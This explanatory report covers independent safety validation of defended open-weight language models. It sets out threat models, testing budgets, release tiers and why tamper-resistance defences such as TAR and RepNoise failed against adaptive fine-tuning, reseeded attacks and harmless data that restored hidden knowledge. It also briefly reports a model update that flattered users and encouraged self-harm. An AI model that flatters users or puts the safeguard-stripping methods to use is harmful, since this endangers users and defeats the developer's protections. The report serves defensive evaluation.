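# Independent safety validation of defended open-weight models before deployment

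## Defended open-weight models and the two decisions that validation informs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some developers publish an open-weight language model with a defence, meaning they have trained or edited it so that its safeguards should survive modification by the people who download it. Independent safety validation tests whether a defended model is as safe as its developer claims. The testers neither built the defence nor depend on its passing. Their findings can inform two deployment decisions: whether the developer should publish the weights, and whether an organisation that has downloaded a copy should run it in a live service.

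### What a download contains

A model's weights are its parameters, billions of numbers set during training. To answer a request, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and obtains a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same weights produce the model's grammar, its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to decline certain requests, so a developer cannot lock the safety behavior separately.

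"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, that most developers who publish weights do not release their training code and data. A validator can therefore test the model freely but can check a claim about what the developer left out of the training data only indirectly, through the model's behaviour.

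Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. At each step, the user's software runs some examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of the original training, so a clinic can afford to adapt a general model to medical note-taking. With other examples, the same procedure trains a model to stop refusing requests.

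Many safeguards on a hosted chatbot are separate programs that the provider runs around the model, rather than part of its weights. One program screens requests before they reach the model, and another screens answers before they reach the user. Customers cannot switch these programs off because they run on the provider's computers. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine without the screening programs, which takes no more skill than running the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such filters very valuable to publish alongside a model, but trivial for anyone with access to the model to disable.

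Leaving out a filter does not change the model itself. Tampering does. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for measuring resistance to it, defines tampering as modification of a model's weights or of its latent representations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it works. Nobody need intend any harm, since fine-tuning on innocent data can weaken safeguards too. Deliberate tampering is common, though. One form, "abliteration", edits a model so that it stops refusing requests of any sort, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. (That is a count of search results, and many of them are probably variants of the same few models.)

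### How developers defend a model

Refusal training is the oldest and most widespread defence. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines new requests of the same kind. The dangerous knowledge may well remain in the model, which makes this a refusal-based defence. Further fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps on harmful examples have repeatedly been enough.

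A second family of defences trains the model against simulated tampering. During training, the developer attacks the model as a hostile user would, then adjusts it so that the attack achieves less. The hope, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), is that removing the safeguard will take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Results so far fall well short of that. According to Casper and colleagues, papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes a batch of examples. Models with longer-lasting defences tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

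Other developers use "unlearning", which further trains or edits a finished model to remove its knowledge of a chosen subject, such as the handling of dangerous pathogens. This is meant to leave nothing for an attacker to extract after breaking the model's refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that these techniques have tended to obscure the knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored it.

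In data filtering, the developer removes documents on the dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from them. It is the most promising of the knowledge-limiting defences. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, it was about ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. However, it can also remove useful abilities. Like unlearning, it does not stop a user from supplying the missing information by pasting a textbook chapter into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine.

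External guardrails, the filters described above, are usually smaller models that classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Anyone can download Llama Guard and WildGuard, for example. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes such guardrails as useful at deployment but unable to prevent changes to the weights. Developers combine these methods, so a validator has to check whether each layer is still present after someone downloads the model.

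### What open weights are good for

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the weights private, but others would then lose the benefits of open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues note that published weights let people with far smaller budgets build on the result, for instance by adapting a model to a minority language that no large company serves. Users can also run the model on their own hardware and keep sensitive data away from third parties. Open-weight models are often cheaper too. The bank Revolut reported a 90% fall in coding costs after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

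Outside scrutiny is the benefit of open weights that is closest to validation. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internals and attack it in ways that no hosted service permits. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Having more researchers examine a model makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw, but does not guarantee it.

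AI companies disagree about whether this openness helps safety on balance. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days that he did not accept that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests at stake. CBS News describes a case that supports the letter's argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on leading closed models had blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack. A tamper-resistant defence could block the same work, and if every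 open model had one, the investigator would have no less restricted model to turn to. Validators should therefore count lost usefulness against the defence.

### Publishing the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be an adversary, from a student to a state laboratory. They can work on their own hardware for as long as they like, unmonitored. The developer of a hosted model can detect misuse and respond. Anthropic, for example, recently discovered that customers had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do so because the requests passed through its own systems, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model has no such record.

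The decision to publish a model's weights is also final. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to a previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere.

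A developer can release a model in stages, giving auditors full access first and then extending it to more people. This allows more time to find faults, but the last stage is still irreversible.

Some developers have begun to write the distinction into policy. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, published a risk framework on 3 December 2026 that assesses downloadable weights and hosted services separately. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each area of risk. DeepSeek may release a model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. At the top tier, DeepSeek will not publish weights without documented evidence of a safety margin. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de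 suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) stresses that approval for the website or the programming interface does not carry over to the weights. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Alibaba has withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, and Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it.

DeepSeek's framework also requires testing release candidates with the service-level safeguards switched off. This is the right first test because it reproduces the model as anyone can download and run it without modifying it. On its own, though, it would not cover fine-tuning or any other form of tampering.

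### Running a downloaded copy

Production deployment reverses most of this. The operator, such as a bank or a hospital, holds the weights on its own servers, and its users can usually only send prompts. External guardrails are useful here because the people they are meant to stop cannot remove them. The operator can log requests, block an abusive account, change the filters overnight or withdraw the model. These measures cannot undo harm that has already happened, but they limit how long a mistake lasts.

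The operator also takes on work that the provider of a hosted model would otherwise do. It inherits the model's flaws, and no developer can push a fix to its servers. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, quoted by Cybernews, says the business is responsible for securing the whole system that includes the model. The operator may even weaken the model's refusals without noticing, by fine-tuning it on the operator's own records. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year, so a growing number of organisations will face this decision.

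### One model, two answers

A hypothetical defended model has 8 billion parameters. Its developer filtered texts on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, taught the model to refuse help with cyberattacks, hardened those refusals against simulated tampering, and offers a guardrail model alongside it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 16 gigabytes, so they fit on a single high-end graphics card, and anyone who owns one can work on them for months.

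Before publishing, the developer needs to know what the model can do once a capable team has stripped its safeguards. The guardrail model is irrelevant to that, and so, very nearly, is the rate at which the untouched model refuses. What counts is how much computation, data and skill the strongest attack needed, and how far the stripped model would then help someone beyond what existing models and other tools already offer, a quantity that Bengio and colleagues discuss as "marginal risk". Suppose the testers break the refusals in an afternoon, then find that the stripped model knows little about pathogens and is no better at planning an intrusion than older models on the same website. The hardening has failed, and yet the release may be defensible, because there was little behind the refusals to protect. (Bengio and colleagues add a warning: a series of small increases, each acceptable alone,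 can amount to a large one.)

Now a bank wants to use the same model to answer customers' questions. The bank learns little from the afternoon's work because its customers cannot access the weights. It needs to know whether the complete system, including the guardrail model, the bank's instructions and the documents it supplies, withstands hostile prompts. It also needs to know whether its fine-tuned and compressed copy still behaves like the model the testers examined. If customers can get the system to disclose other people's account details, it is unfit for the bank, even if publishing the weights would be harmless. Conversely, a model with expert knowledge of pathogens could serve the bank for years behind good filters without anyone extracting that knowledge, and still be far too dangerous to publish.

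Passing validation for one decision therefore does not count as passing for the other, and a validation report is hard to use for either if it does not specify which decision it was written for.

### How much anyone knows about these defences

Bengio and colleagues list the real-world efficacy of technical measures against misuse of open-weight models as a key evidence gap. Developers have started using these measures in releases. OpenAI, for instance, reported that versions of its gpt-oss models deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds. This is useful evidence about what the models could do, but it comes from the developer and does not show that any safeguard survived the fine-tuning. By contrast, attackers in other research disabled safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues also consider the robustness of safeguards hard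 to evaluate reliably, so the safeguards' effect on real attackers remains uncertain.

Part of the problem is that few people have tested these defences. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks on it before release. *TamperBench* found that researchers who tested defences used different attacks, assumed different attackers and measured success differently, so their results are hard to compare. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours investment in built-in safeguards but calls them early-stage and technically demanding.

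Better benchmarks would close only some of the gap. Once the weights are public, nobody can count the people who tried to break a defended model and gave up, and successful attacks appear on Hugging Face or in an incident report, if at all. Evidence from use will therefore always be incomplete, so a developer has to learn most of what it can about its defence before it publishes the weights.

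## Stating what the defence must withstand and how much testing that warrants

A validator can test whether a defence holds against a particular attacker with particular means, but nobody can test the claim "this model is safe", because it doesn't specify what would count as failure. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project that quotes Krueger, recommends writing down the assumptions about the attacker before the evaluation begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer can wait for the results and then pick an attacker that its model withstood.

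### A claim in five parts

A testable claim specifies a harm domain, an attacker, the attacker's budget, a measure of harm and a pass mark. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model advertises that its "safeguards against cyber misuse are robust to fine-tuning". The table gives a version of this claim that a validator could check, using illustrative numbers.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
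|---|---|
| Harm domain | Help with breaking into computer networks |
| Attacker | One skilled developer who knows how the defence works, has no training in computer security and uses public tools |
| Attacker budget | 500 hours of graphics-card time in total, 5,000 training examples, four weeks and 20 attempts |
| Measure of harm | The share of 300 harmful requests that the modified model fulfils, counting only attempts that leave it with at least 90% of its original score on tests of general ability |
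| Pass mark | No attempt raises the share above 10% |

Each harm domain needs its own claim. For pathogens, the same developer claims that the model lacks the knowledge, so a count of refusals would be the wrong measure. A better one would be the model's score on a test such as SecureBio's VCT, which Zhang describes as 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, on the know-how needed in a virology laboratory.

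Developers are often vague about the attacker. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies that twelve leading AI developers had published by April 2026. Many used labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them, and some, including Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, described no attacker at all. The AI company Magic gave the most specific description, of a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing power on attacking critical infrastructure. A tester could design an experiment around that description. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing of the kind, though the count predates DeepSeek's framework. Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money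 and time.

The number of attempts in the budget can decide the result. If an attack works one time in fifty and the attempts are independent, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in five tries and an 87% chance in a hundred.

The 90% rule in the table is the utility constraint. It is needed because heavy fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but writes nonsense, which is no use to an attacker. The constraint can also be too strict, since a model that can no longer write French may still write working malware. Testers should therefore choose tests of abilities relevant to the harm in question.

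### Who might attack, and who benefits

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, sort potential attackers into four tiers:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single server and use public tools to fine-tune or edit the model.
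- Professional teams can retrain all of the model's weights and build it into larger automated systems.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the team that made the model.

The claim in the table covers a skilled developer, so a pass would tell a reader nothing about professional teams.

The tiers do not include budgets, so a validator has to add them. The US research organisation RAND set budgets for attackers in its work on the theft of model weights. One of its five categories, as Zhang summarises it, is a single proficient person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Concordia AI and Z.AI also rank attackers mainly by what they can do to a model. A first-rate machine-learning team may know nothing about growing a virus, so a claim about pathogens should specify the attacker's knowledge of biology as well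 as the tier.

Tests of open-weight models should not treat professional teams as a rare exception, even though ordinary users are the most numerous. Concordia AI and Z.AI explain that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without modifying anything. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, has also warned that adversaries can remove safeguards and freely distribute the model, and the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face show that people already do this. If stripping a model cost $50,000 and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be $5 per person. The budget in a claim should therefore be that of the most capable team likely to republish the model, and the measure of harm should reflect what an ordinary user could do with the stripped copy.

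However, republishing a model does not reduce the hardware needed to run it. The 8-billion-parameter model fits on one graphics card, but the largest models need far more, so Concordia AI and Z.AI expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. The shortcut of using a republished copy matters most for smaller models, which tend to be less capable.

### Lower thresholds for open weights

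A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that this threshold should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model. They weigh where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A hosted provider can reduce part of the risk by monitoring use and banning accounts. Publishing the weights gives all four tiers of attacker access, and the developer cannot exclude any of them. A score on a test of dangerous skills that is tolerable for a hosted model can therefore be too high for an open-weight one.

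Concordia AI and Z.AI also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a guarded model and a copy stripped of its safeguards widens as models grow. A threshold based on guarded models' scores would therefore protect people less as models grow. But open weights also help defenders, and the two organisations would let thresholds rise if the community proves good at finding and countering threats.

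Validators could easily count the same danger twice. Concordia AI and Z.AI apply the lower threshold to a model's ability as released, and they also want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. If testers measure a model's ability after stripping its safeguards, the score already includes the effect of losing them, so testers should not also lower the threshold for that reason. They may still lower it because nobody can monitor or recall the weights. The framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, so that is a matter of judgement.

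### What people can already get elsewhere

Even a highly capable model may add little danger if people can get the same help elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be evaluated by marginal risk, the difference a release makes compared with existing alternatives. Concordia AI and Z.AI agree, but note that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with those alternatives.

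The choice of baseline can change the answer. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss, after harmful fine-tuning, was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, but may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and cut off their access, so an attacker could not count on getting o3's full ability. Existing open-weight models are the fairer baseline, because anyone can remove their safeguards too.

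The baseline also changes over time. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute sees this lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to prepare. A release that would add a lot of risk in January might add little by June, which is a reason to delay it rather than abandon it. A marginal-risk result therefore needs a date and a list of the models compared. Because small increases in risk can add up, Concordia AI and Z.AI also ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

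An unremarkable model can pass this comparison even after its defence has failed, so validators should report the two results separately. Otherwise readers may mistake an unremarkable model for a well-defended one.

### Green, yellow and red

Concordia AI and Z.AI turn the assessment into one of three release decisions. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights in full because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people strip the model's safeguards or fine-tune it for harm. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures, so the developer restricts or stages the release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, the model has crossed a line the framework treats as unacceptable, for example in cyber offence or biological threats, and the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

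A defended model qualifies for the green zone if its stripped copy is harmless, or if the defence will hold against whoever is likely to attack it. Outside testers have confirmed so little durability so far that a model with seriously dangerous abilities behind its safeguards seems unlikely to qualify today. The yellow zone offers less protection for open weights than for a hosted model, where its measures include identity checks on users and filters on requests. The developer loses both once anyone can download the weights. A restricted release protects people only for as long as the approved recipients keep the weights to themselves.

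Z.AI helped to write rules that apply to its own products. Three of the framework's eight named contributors work there, and its example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, with Z.AI's own announcements as the evidence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* is less favourable. It describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2 and concludes that open-weight models are a few months behind the leaders on capability but far behind on safety. The case for release zones does not depend on Z.AI's record, and *Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety. But Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on their tolerance for risk. A developer's own "green" rating is therefore weak evidence until someone else has checked it.

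### How much testing is enough

Testing a model against every tier of attacker in every harm domain would cost more than most developers could justify. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) approaches the problem through proportionality, a binding principle of EU law. The paper explains that an evaluation required by a regulator must pass a three-step test of suitability, necessity and balance.

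To provide enough information about a risk, an evaluation should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful differences in performance, relate to a specific route to harm and follow sound measurement practice. The refusal rate of an unmodified model, for example, is not a suitable basis for a release decision.

An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would be as effective. Burden includes computing power, staff time and interference with the developer's business. If a two-day attack reveals as much as a two-month attack, the regulator should require only the two-day attack. An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information it provides, given how risky the model appears and how large the developer is.

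Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones when the results are unclear or worrying. Their example is the risk that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code. HonestCyberEval gives the model segments of code that contain planted flaws, which makes the task easier and the test cheap. A model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If the model succeeds, evaluators can turn to BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security professionals, or to CyberGym, which is highly realistic and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

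Validators need to adapt this sequence for a defended model. A model that declines to answer can score the same as one that does not know the answer, so the quick capability test should use a copy that no longer refuses. Quick attacks on the defence are conclusive only when they succeed. If an afternoon of fine-tuning within the stated budget removes the safeguards, the claim has failed and a more intensive attack would add little. If the safeguards survive, the testers have learned little and must try more intensive attacks.

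Testing should also be proportionate after the first round. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after a material change, such as one to its training data, ability to use tools or release method. The developer then avoids repeating every test without relying on outdated results.

There is no formula for when to stop testing. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to work out how much information is enough and when two evaluations are equally effective. More testing may not settle the matter. Zhang recounts that Anthropic, which can afford more testing than most companies, still could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. For open weights, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*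 (2026), it is unclear how to estimate rigorously what a model might do after realistic tampering.

Few developers of open-weight models are likely to test too much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND publication, proposes four practices, labelled PE1 to PE4, to address risks that evaluations designed for closed models overlook. It also reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026, and finds that one met all four and most met none. The review compares developers' practices with the publication's own proposal, so it does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous, and some may be too weak to need much testing. Patricia Paskov and Sunishchal Dev co-wrote both this publication and the *Science* article, and Stephen Casper, another RAND co-author, gave feedback on the Concordia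 AI and Z.AI framework. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker support than agreement among separate groups would be.

### The burden on small developers

Small developers may object that only large companies can afford this much testing. Casper and colleagues point out that tampering tests are particularly hard to run across many models because fine-tuning and other modifications take so much computing power. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. If testing requirements drove small developers out, users would also lose some of the benefits of open weights.

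Much of this burden disappears if the requirements depend on what the model can do. Concordia AI and Z.AI limit their framework to models whose abilities in dangerous domains approach or match the frontier. They reserve the most intensive evaluation and third-party audits for releases that exceed the best closed models. They consider simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry sufficient for releases well below the frontier. A start-up that adapts a small model for medical note-taking would therefore have few requirements to meet.

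The attacker's budget also limits the tester's costs. In the illustrative claim, the attacker has 500 hours of graphics-card time, which would cost $1,500 at an assumed $3 an hour. Repeating that for 15 kinds of attack would cost $22,500. Skilled staff would add to the bill, but a company that could afford to train the model could probably afford to test it at this level. A claim about well-resourced attackers would cost far more to test, since their means are comparable to the developer's.

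However, a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's, since five people can fine-tune a near-frontier open-weight model and release the result. Mougan and colleagues take a developer's size into account, but also give considerable weight to continuing to test until evaluators have adequate confidence in their risk estimate. A firm that cannot pay for that testing can limit its claim to ordinary users or make no claim of tamper resistance, but neither would justify publishing a model that might be dangerous once its defences are removed. In that case, the firm can offer the model as a hosted service and keep the weights private until someone has tested them.

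## Why a defence that passes one attack suite can fail another

Suppose testers try 20 attacks on the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model, and the most successful one gets it to fulfil 6% of the harmful requests. The claimed limit is 10%, so the defence passes. A month later, someone else with the same budget tries a different attack and gets the model to fulfil 80% of them. The testers' figure was correct, but it applied only to the attacks they had run.

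Let U be the set of all attacks that the adversary could carry out within the stated budget, A the attack suite, and h(a) the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils after attack a. Every attack in A is also in U, so

max { h(a) : a ∈ A } ≤ max { h(a) : a ∈ U }

Testers measure the highest success rate among the attacks they run, while the developer's claim is about the highest success rate among all the attacks it covers. Adding an attack to the suite can raise the measured maximum but not lower it, so a longer suite gives a better estimate of the worst case. The estimate is still only a lower bound, because an untested attack may succeed more often.

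U is also very large. An attacker chooses whether to fine-tune the model and, if so, the training data, the number of steps, the size of each step and how many weights to change. Even repeating an attack with a new random seed, the number that fixes details such as the order of the examples, gives a different member of U.

An average over the suite is an even weaker guide, because it cannot exceed the worst result. On a test with four possible answers to each question, guessing scores 25%. If 24 attacks leave a model at 27% and two bring it to 65%, the average is about 30%, which looks close to guessing, but an attacker would use one of the two that reach 65%.

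### Training against a sample of attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a prominent example of a defence that trains a model against simulated tampering. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has an ordinary, fragile safeguard. They simulate an attacker who fine-tunes it for 64 steps and measure how far the attack has got. Then they go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same attack would achieve less. For dangerous knowledge they repeat this 750 times, drawing on a small set of attacks. In simplified notation, they look for the weights θ that minimise

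λ · E[ T(a(θ)) ] + μ · R(θ), with a drawn from A₀

Here A₀ is the set of training attacks and a(θ) is the weights after attack a. T is a penalty that is high when the attack has succeeded, and E is its average over the attacks drawn. R is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities, and λ and μ set the balance between the two penalties. When the aim is to block dangerous knowledge, T is lowest if the attacked model's predictions of the next fragment of text remain as uncertain as possible. When the aim is to preserve refusals, T is low if the attacked model still favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

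This expression covers only the attacks in A₀ and averages the results across them, so training can produce a defence that does badly against one attack if it does well against the others. As an approximation, the developers also treat the attack's changes as a fixed amount added to the original weights, because working out exactly how each weight affects the outcome of 64 further training steps may not be feasible.

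For biosecurity, A₀ contained six attacks. All six changed every weight in the model, used the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and lasted equally long. They differed only in their data and in the size of each step. TAR could still protect against other attacks if whatever stops these six also stops the rest, but only testing can establish that.

### TAR's own results

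Tamirisa and colleagues tested the TAR defence on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity. They scored it on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. The TAR model answered 28.1% correctly before any attack and 35.2% on average afterwards, while four other defences averaged between 61% and 66% after the same attacks. The TAR model averaged 27.1% across 24 attacks in chemistry and 28.6% across 24 in cybersecurity.

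These results show some protection against attacks outside the training sample. The test attacks ran for 500 steps, almost eight times as long as those in training, and two of them used text about dangerous biology that was not used to train the defence. The defence also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that TAR's robustness varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and against some step sizes outside the training range. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The paper attributes the variation to TAR's sensitivity to the attacks it samples in training. All six of those attacks changed every weight, so an attack that leaves most weights unchanged was a likely weak point.

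The average score hides how well the strongest attacks worked. Tamirisa and colleagues report scores near guessing for nearly all the attacks, yet the biosecurity average is ten points above guessing, so a few attacks must have done far better than the rest. If 22 of the 26 attacks had left the model at 29%, for example, the other four would have averaged 69%, almost the undefended score. The average also depends on the mix of attacks. Twenty of the 26 fine-tune on the same dataset, and only two are parameter-efficient. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* to an earlier version of the suite, in which the most effective attack accounted for two of 28 entries. They recommend emphasising the worst case.

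The version of TAR that protects refusals did much worse. After five fine-tuning attacks, it fulfilled 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. Before any attack, it fulfilled 31.4%, compared with the ordinary model's 14.7%.

### Knowledge that the defence hides but does not remove

Qi and colleagues reran the published tests on TAR and on RepNoise, a 2024 defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful requests towards random noise. The models are small and old by now, and TAR's designers have since corrected some of the faults. The case studies are still useful because they trace each failure to a cause.

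One cause is that the defence never removed the dangerous knowledge from the model. Qi and colleagues reasoned that harmless training data cannot teach dangerous facts, so a model that regains dangerous knowledge after harmless fine-tuning must have kept it all along. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. They then fine-tuned the TAR model on text that its designers had selected as safe for the model to remember, and its biosecurity score largely recovered as well. The TAR result is slightly weaker evidence because the safe text consisted of biology passages sorted by a language model, which may have included some relevant ones by mistake.

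An earlier TAR model failed without any change to its weights. It scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions when the testers compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, but above 45% when they put the same questions in its usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to their training data, in which the supposedly harmless text contained a good deal of material on the dangerous subject. Retraining removed the weakness, but Qi and colleagues found the new model overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

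A defence that hides knowledge has to block every way of recovering it. TAR's tests covered many variants of fine-tuning, but the earlier model was vulnerable to another kind of attack.

### An obstacle to one way of training

Fine-tuning depends on the gradient, a calculation of how to change each weight to reduce the error. Qi and colleagues found that the TAR model's gradients were extremely large during the first few steps of some attacks. They suspect that the attacker's training therefore changes the weights so much that it damages the model. If so, the attack fails because the training went wrong, and the knowledge the attacker wanted may still be in the model.

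To test this, they made the fine-tuning start more gently. The error then fell smoothly to zero, and the biosecurity score largely recovered every time. The defence had obstructed only certain ways of running the optimiser, so an attacker who understood how it worked could use a different one.

Tamirisa and colleagues had run into a similar problem while developing TAR. When they trained the model simply to maximise the attacker's error, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack but did little to stop later ones. They switched to the penalty based on uncertainty, which held back the simulated attacker at every step. In one of their tests, the attacker's error stayed high for 1,000 steps, but the experiment with the gentler start suggests that this apparent durability may have depended on how the attack began.

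Adaptive attacks target this kind of weakness, and they have beaten other kinds of defence too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used them to break 12 defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero.

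### Lucky runs and weak test code

A defence can also pass because the testers ran an attack once and it happened to fail. Qi and colleagues took three of the attacks that TAR's designers had published and ran each one five times with different seeds, using the same code and defended model. In the published results, two of the attacks had appeared to fail completely, and the third had brought the biosecurity score to about 45%. Those figures were genuine, since they fell within the range of the new results, but the best new run of each attack brought the score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

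RepNoise's original test code always presented the examples in the same order, so its results had no randomness. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the most successful of five attack runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three step sizes they tried.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found a software fault that caused part of the problem. A widely used library had overridden their seeds, so the test attacks presented examples only in orders already used to train the defence. After they corrected this, TAR's protection varied from run to run at 1,000 steps but held steady at 500. They had first claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but in the revised paper they claim resistance to hundreds of steps. They also average three runs of each attack, which fairly describes a typical attempt, but an attacker can make many attempts and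 keep the best result.

The quality of the attack code also mattered. When Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' custom training code with a standard library, the attacks on both defences generally became more reliable. RepNoise's code had included the blank padding that fills out short examples when calculating the attacker's error, so the attack partly trained the model to predict blanks. About 75% of the test questions had also appeared in the data the designers used to train both the defence and the attack. This overlap could have made either the defence or the attack look stronger, so the resulting score is hard to interpret.

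### Tuning on the test attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues report that they chose many of TAR's test attacks early on, then added others that had broken intermediate versions of the defence. One of these combined dangerous and harmless text in stages. Against a TAR model that had not trained on anything similar, it raised the biosecurity score to 58.7%. After they included a shorter version of the attack in the training, the score under the full attack fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

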